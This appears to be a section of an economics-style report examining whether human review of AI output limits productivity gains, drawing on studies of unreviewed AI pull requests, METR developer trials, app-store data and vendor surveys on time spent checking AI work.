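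### Code that nobody else reads

Open-source projects often don't require a second person to approve a change. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) studied pull requests on GitHub. Most of the AI-generated ones got no review, and AI agents did most of the reviewing of the rest. Human-written pull requests in the same projects were more likely to get feedback from people.

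*On Autopilot?* (2026) looked at changes people made with AI's help. Of those that projects accepted, 79% had no review or comment from anyone else. Projects also accepted AI-assisted changes faster than other changes. Contributors with little ownership of a project's code got their AI-assisted changes through with less scrutiny than core members did.

Review held up better at 224 organisations with prominent AI projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no trace of AI, the same share as in early 2024. The share was typically eight percentage points lower for pull requests with a trace of AI. That gap disappears when the calculation is weighted by contributor, so it may come from a few very active people. But reviewers wrote fewer comments per thousand lines on every kind of pull request.

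AI-written changes therefore moved through review more slowly at a company that still expected some review, and faster in open-source projects that mostly did not. This fits the earlier distinction between a limit on quantity and a build-up of risk. The faster pace in open-source projects is weak evidence of danger, because many of them are one person's hobby, where a bad change harms hardly anyone.

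### From code to software that people use

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how much of AI's gains in writing code carry through to product releases. They studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer active in the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effects of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

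| Weekly activity | Level after adoption, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved bundles of related changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Developers may adopt a new tool just as they start a busy period, which would make the tool seem more effective than it is. To test for this, the researchers ran the same comparison on two products without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits. Docker, a tool for packaging software, raised them by 23%, compared with 180% for AI.

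The steep fall from code to releases resembles the weak links in Jones and Tonetti's model. From the autocomplete figures, Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the code that reaches a stage and the human effort there. They also estimate that a 1% increase in incoming code at first raises a stage's output by about 0.75%. With those values, even unlimited code would raise the next stage's output by at most 59% if people there did no more work than before. The researchers call their model highly stylised.

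Reviewing code is only one of the steps people take before a release. They also combine the pieces, decide what to include and prepare the launch. Counting releases may also understate the gain, because a team that releases every second Friday will record the same number however much each release contains. Agents raised the number of files, commits and pull requests by more than the model predicted for a tool that only writes code, which suggests that they already do some of the later work.

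More software is reaching the public, but people are not using more of it. The number of new apps on Apple's store rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. Demirer and colleagues measured use by total ratings in the first three months after launch, which stayed roughly level. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79% to 86%. Downloads of new Android apps were also flat, and downloads of new Chrome extensions kept falling.

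### Are the developers really faster?

In early 2025, it was reasonable to suspect that AI only made programmers feel faster, which would help explain the gap between activity and results. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked 16 experienced open-source developers to work on their own tasks and randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, although they believed it had helped.

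That result is now out of date. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI cut task time by 18% among the ten developers from the first trial, with a plausible range from 38% less to 9% more. Among the 47 new recruits, it cut task time by 4%, with a plausible range from 15% less to 9% more.

The true savings were probably larger. Some developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who took part held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) concludes that recent models speed developers up materially, but that this kind of trial can no longer measure by how much.

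METR has since tried cheaper methods. Its *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used an AI model to estimate how long seven METR staff would have taken to do tasks without the coding agent they had used. The estimated time savings ranged from 1.5 to 13 times, which METR treats as an upper limit on the real productivity gain.

In METR's (2026) survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question. Both figures may be too high, since the developers in the first trial had overestimated AI's benefit by about 40 percentage points. The gap between them may arise because people use their extra speed for things that were not worth doing before, such as building an interactive dashboard for data that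 few colleagues will look at. In an analysis of Anthropic's researchers, METR (2026) suggests that some of the code AI adds might be worth only 5% to 20% as much as ordinary code. Such low-value work would make output grow faster than results even if reviewers had unlimited time.

### Hours spent checking in offices

Outside programming, most figures on time spent checking AI output come from surveys by business software companies. Accounting Today's *Time saved by AI partially canceled out by time spent checking AI* collects results from Sage, Foxit, Workday and Insightsoftware. People Matters reports a similar survey by Glean, which calls the work of making AI output usable "botsitting".

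| Vendor | What it sells | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Sage | Accounting software | 48% of finance staff spend at least 15 hours a week on verification |
| Foxit | Document software | Ordinary users save 3 hours 36 minutes a week with AI and spend 3 hours 50 minutes reviewing its output |
| Workday | Personnel and finance software | Correcting and rewriting poor output takes up 37% of the time saved |
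| Insightsoftware | Financial reporting software | Checking AI output often creates extra work for 20% of users, and sometimes for another 63% |
| Glean | Workplace search and AI assistants | Workers spend 6.4 hours a week on botsitting |

These vendors have an interest in the answer, because several of them sell AI that they present as easier to trust. The surveys also rely on people's memories and define checking differently. Sage's figure is the hardest to interpret, because accountants spent much of their week verifying things long before AI and the survey gives no earlier figure for comparison. Foxit's result implies that ordinary users lose 14 minutes a week by using AI. If that were true, many would presumably stop, unless their employers required them to use it or they valued something other than time.

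Some of the checking falls on people other than the AI's user. In a September 2025 survey by BetterUp, a coaching company, and the Stanford Social Media Lab, 40% of 1,150 US employees said that in the previous month they had received "workslop", meaning AI-generated work that looks finished but is not good enough to use. In law, the recipient might be a judge who has to check a careless lawyer's citations. Like Lijo, *AI Debt* (2026) warns that studies of the person using the AI miss this burden on others, but it does not estimate how large the burden is.

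Karen Feigh, an engineer at Georgia Tech who studies how people work with automated systems, calls all this the "verification burden". Her essay *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (Kansas Press Association, 2026) draws mainly on psychology. A review of 86 studies found that people remember what they have produced much better than what they have only read, so a reviewer starts with a weaker grasp of the work than its author would have. A reviewer who has found no errors also cannot be sure there are none, whereas a writer usually knows when a draft is done. Airport screeners miss rare threats more often than common ones, and reviewers of a mostly reliable agent may have the same trouble. People are also less likely to correct a mistake if correcting it takes a lot of work.

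This research explains why checking is tiring and why people do less of it than they should, but it doesn't show how much time checking takes. Feigh writes that the research does not establish a universal "tax" on AI's benefits. Her example of lost time is METR's first trial, which METR's later results have superseded.

Workers who trust AI seem to check it less. In a survey of 319 knowledge workers by Microsoft Research and Carnegie Mellon University, described in Campus Technology's *Study* (2025), those with more confidence in AI reported thinking less critically about its output. Those with more confidence in their own skills reported putting more effort into verifying and improving it. So if a survey finds that workers spend little time checking, the AI may be good or the workers may be careless.

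A shortage of checkers should also increase demand for people whose job is to judge work. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) scored occupations by how much of their work is carrying out tasks rather than evaluating them. It found a long-running difference between the two kinds of occupation, but no clear break when AI arrived. Between 2022 and 2025, jobs that mostly involve carrying out tasks shrank faster in sectors where a larger share of firms had used AI in 2017. The pattern disappeared when the researchers weighted AI use by employment, and they could not separate AI's effect from that of other software. Identifying AI's effect would require data that link each firm's AI use to whom it hires and how new workers progress.

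### Other explanations for the gap

Weak demand explains the app stores better than it explains the software company. The new apps had passed whatever checks their developers and the stores required, so a shortage of reviewers did not keep them from the public. Poor checking could still have let bad apps through. Crash reports and the share of people who keep an app after trying it would help separate bad apps from good ones that nobody discovered. Demirer and colleagues had neither, and also warn that a year may be too short for new apps to find users. At the software company, by contrast, changes queued for careful review. But the target encouraged developers to submit more changes, so the queue does not show that customers wanted them.

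Firms may also be slow to reorganise. He and colleagues found that developers' output rose by only about 12% at first, and that later gains depended on how heavily they used AI. The heaviest quarter of users roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing. Most firms are at a much earlier stage. TechInformed's *Google finds that Gemini is reaching majority of jobs* cites a US Census Bureau survey in which 18% of firms had used AI in a business function around the end of 2025. The Next Web's *Harvard Business Review warns AI ‘workslop’ is rotting companies from the inside* reports that Goldman Sachs found no meaningful link between AI adoption and productivity across the economy in March 2026, which is unsurprising with so few users.

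Differences between similar workers also suggest that something other than checking often limits AI use. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) found in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* that AI use has reached many occupations and tasks, but that fewer than half of the workers in most of them use it. Two clerks who process the same invoices face the same risk of errors. If only one uses AI, the reason is probably habit, training or the employer's rules, although that clerk may also be better at checking.

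Scarce computing did not hold back the software company. Its spending on its main AI coding tool rose from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. The later figure is about $19 per pull request, or 12 minutes of an engineer's time at $100 an hour. Price did not seem to decide what other businesses used AI for either. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) found in Anthropic's own customer data that computing and mathematical tasks dominated use even though they cost over 50% more than sales tasks. These figures describe customers who could get the computing they wanted. Sevilla found that demand was growing faster than supply, and if that continues, rationing or higher prices could limit use.

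Unreliable agents are harder to rule out as the limit, because a less reliable agent also needs more checking. CircleCI, which sells automated testing, examined 28 million runs of its customers' build and test processes. O'Reilly's *Coding was never a bottleneck* reports that the number of runs rose by 59%, but that activity on the median team's main branch, the shared version of its code, fell by 7%. Only 70.8% of builds succeeded, the lowest share in five years. Machines did this checking at little cost, so the failures suggest that much of the new code was faulty or did not fit with the rest, which more human reviewers would not have fixed.

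If reliability is the main limit, better models should bring larger gains without any change in review. The evidence is mixed. Demirer and colleagues found that early adopters of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, made many more commits after a stronger model, Opus 4.5, was released in November 2025. A separate study by He and colleagues found no extra gain for AI users over coworkers without AI after that release or two others, but by then only about 36 developers at the company they studied were working without AI, too few for a precise comparison.

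To separate these explanations, a firm could add reviewers to some randomly chosen teams, give others a better model, and compare how much each group's finished work increased. None of these studies did that. The closest case is the software company, which late in the study began letting AI review and approve some changes automatically. Waiting times fell and output kept rising, as they would if human review had been the limit. But the company's developers were also using AI far more by then, so the timing alone is weak evidence that review was the limit.

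### Where checks are cheap

Businesses use AI most in programming, where a test can run in seconds and a faulty change is usually easy to reverse. In Sage's survey, finance departments likewise reported starting with work whose results they could review quickly and trace clearly. Only 9% planned to let AI handle routine transactions broadly without people, and 71% said they would reject a tool that was 99% accurate if it could not explain each decision in readable form. IT Brief New Zealand reports that 34% of respondents to Foxit's survey named trust in AI's output as a barrier to wider use, nearly as many as the 36% who named privacy and security.

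At the other extreme, only a qualified person can check the agent's decisions, as with the prescription renewals in Utah's pilot. State rules set the amount of review in that pilot, so its slow progress is weak evidence of how much checking doctors or patients would have chosen.

Who gains from AI may also depend on how hard its work is to check. Studies cited by He and colleagues found that in customer support, AI helped less experienced workers most. These workers can read a suggested reply in seconds, and the customer soon says whether it helped. In programming, one study they cite found that most of the gains went to experienced developers, who are better at judging code. Other findings don't fit this pattern. He and colleagues found that junior and senior engineers gained about equally at the company they studied, and Demirer and colleagues found larger percentage gains among less active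 developers.

AI raised output by about 44% in the company's projects started since 2022, but by only 12% in its older ones, where the effect was too small to distinguish from chance. Old code often has undocumented quirks that make changes hard to check. But changes to old code are also hard to write, and the newer projects used more modern programming languages, so checking may not be the main reason for the difference.

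The same problem affects the comparison between programming and other fields. Easy testing helps developers of AI models as well as their customers, because a developer can train a model on millions of programming problems and score each answer automatically. Models may therefore be used most in programming because they are best at it. A clearer test would keep the model the same and change only how much work checking takes. For example, a payments office could add a program that compares each payment with the invoice and the delivery note, then record whether managers gave the same agent more invoices to process.
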